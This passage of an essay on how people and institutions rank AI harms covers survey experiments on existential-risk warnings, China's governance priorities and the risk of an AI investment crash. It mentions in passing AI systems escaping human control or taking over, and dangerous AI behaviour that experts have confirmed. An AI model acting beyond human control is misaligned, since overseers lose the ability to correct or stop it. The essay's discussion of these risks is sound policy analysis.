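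A p-value is the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold. Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas distraction would cause decreases, but only one of the six is statistically significant.

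The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely there. However, each person in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while everyone in the third rated all of them. The abstract's claim that existential warnings work "without diminishing" concern about immediate harms is therefore a little stronger than the results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as mixed.

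Participants considered immediate risks, such as bias and lost jobs, more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The scale may have hidden a difference, because someone who rates job losses 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher. Either way, the ratings suggest that few people outside the field multiply severity by the number of victims as Bostrom does.

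A more important limit of the experiments is that a person can rate every risk highly, whereas legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Gebru and Lennard mostly describe these institutional effects.

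Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the warnings increased investment, critics would have to show that the money reduced work on present harms. Companies have their own reason to care about those harms, since a chatbot that insults customers damages the brand.

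Some campaigners have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who puts extinction first might therefore do better to campaign on present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that the public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’" The best-known warning about extinction is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which pollsters have put to students and voters. It does not rank extinction above other harms from AI.

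### Whose harm, and whose priority

Institutions tend to prioritise harms that threaten what they are responsible for. The Chinese government's clearest priority is politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer write that controlling it has been the main reason for the country's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work secondary. The Communist Party sees a chatbot that criticises it as a threat to social order, even if the chatbot injures no one. A Western list of harms would probably omit such criticism or treat its suppression as the harm.

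China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, with more attention than its predecessor to weapons, loss of control and falling demand for labour. It recommends keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, and adding "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control. The government could therefore support the same policy because it fears an AI takeover or because it fears dissent. The rules it enforces are still better evidence of its current priorities than the framework's list of risks.

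Economists and investors worry instead that the AI investment boom will end badly. In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon sets aside extinction and considers this danger, concerned that so much of the economy now depends on AI investment paying off. The largest cloud-computing companies were set to invest about $800 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Earlier technology booms peaked at 2 to 5%. If investment fell by half in 2027, spending equal to 1.25% of GDP would disappear, though some of that money would have gone to imported equipment.

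A crash caused by overpriced AI shares does not require AI to be dangerous, and the risk could be greatest if AI proves less useful than investors hoped. Most schemes for classifying harm leave it out. CSET, for example, requires a link between an AI system's behaviour and the damage, which such a crash lacks. Yet a crash could easily cost more than $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic on the severity scale derived from CSET's categories. A finance ministry might reasonably put this risk near the top of its list while an AI safety institute left it out.

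Interests also affect the people making the arguments. Weldon mentions the cynical view that AI companies exaggerate their technology's power before selling shares to the public. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI, and Canada and Germany recently committed more than $200 million to it. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Gebru's institute depends on having present harms to study. Because everyone who knows enough to rank these harms has some stake in the answer, a stake is a poor reason to dismiss someone's evidence, though it is a reason to check it.
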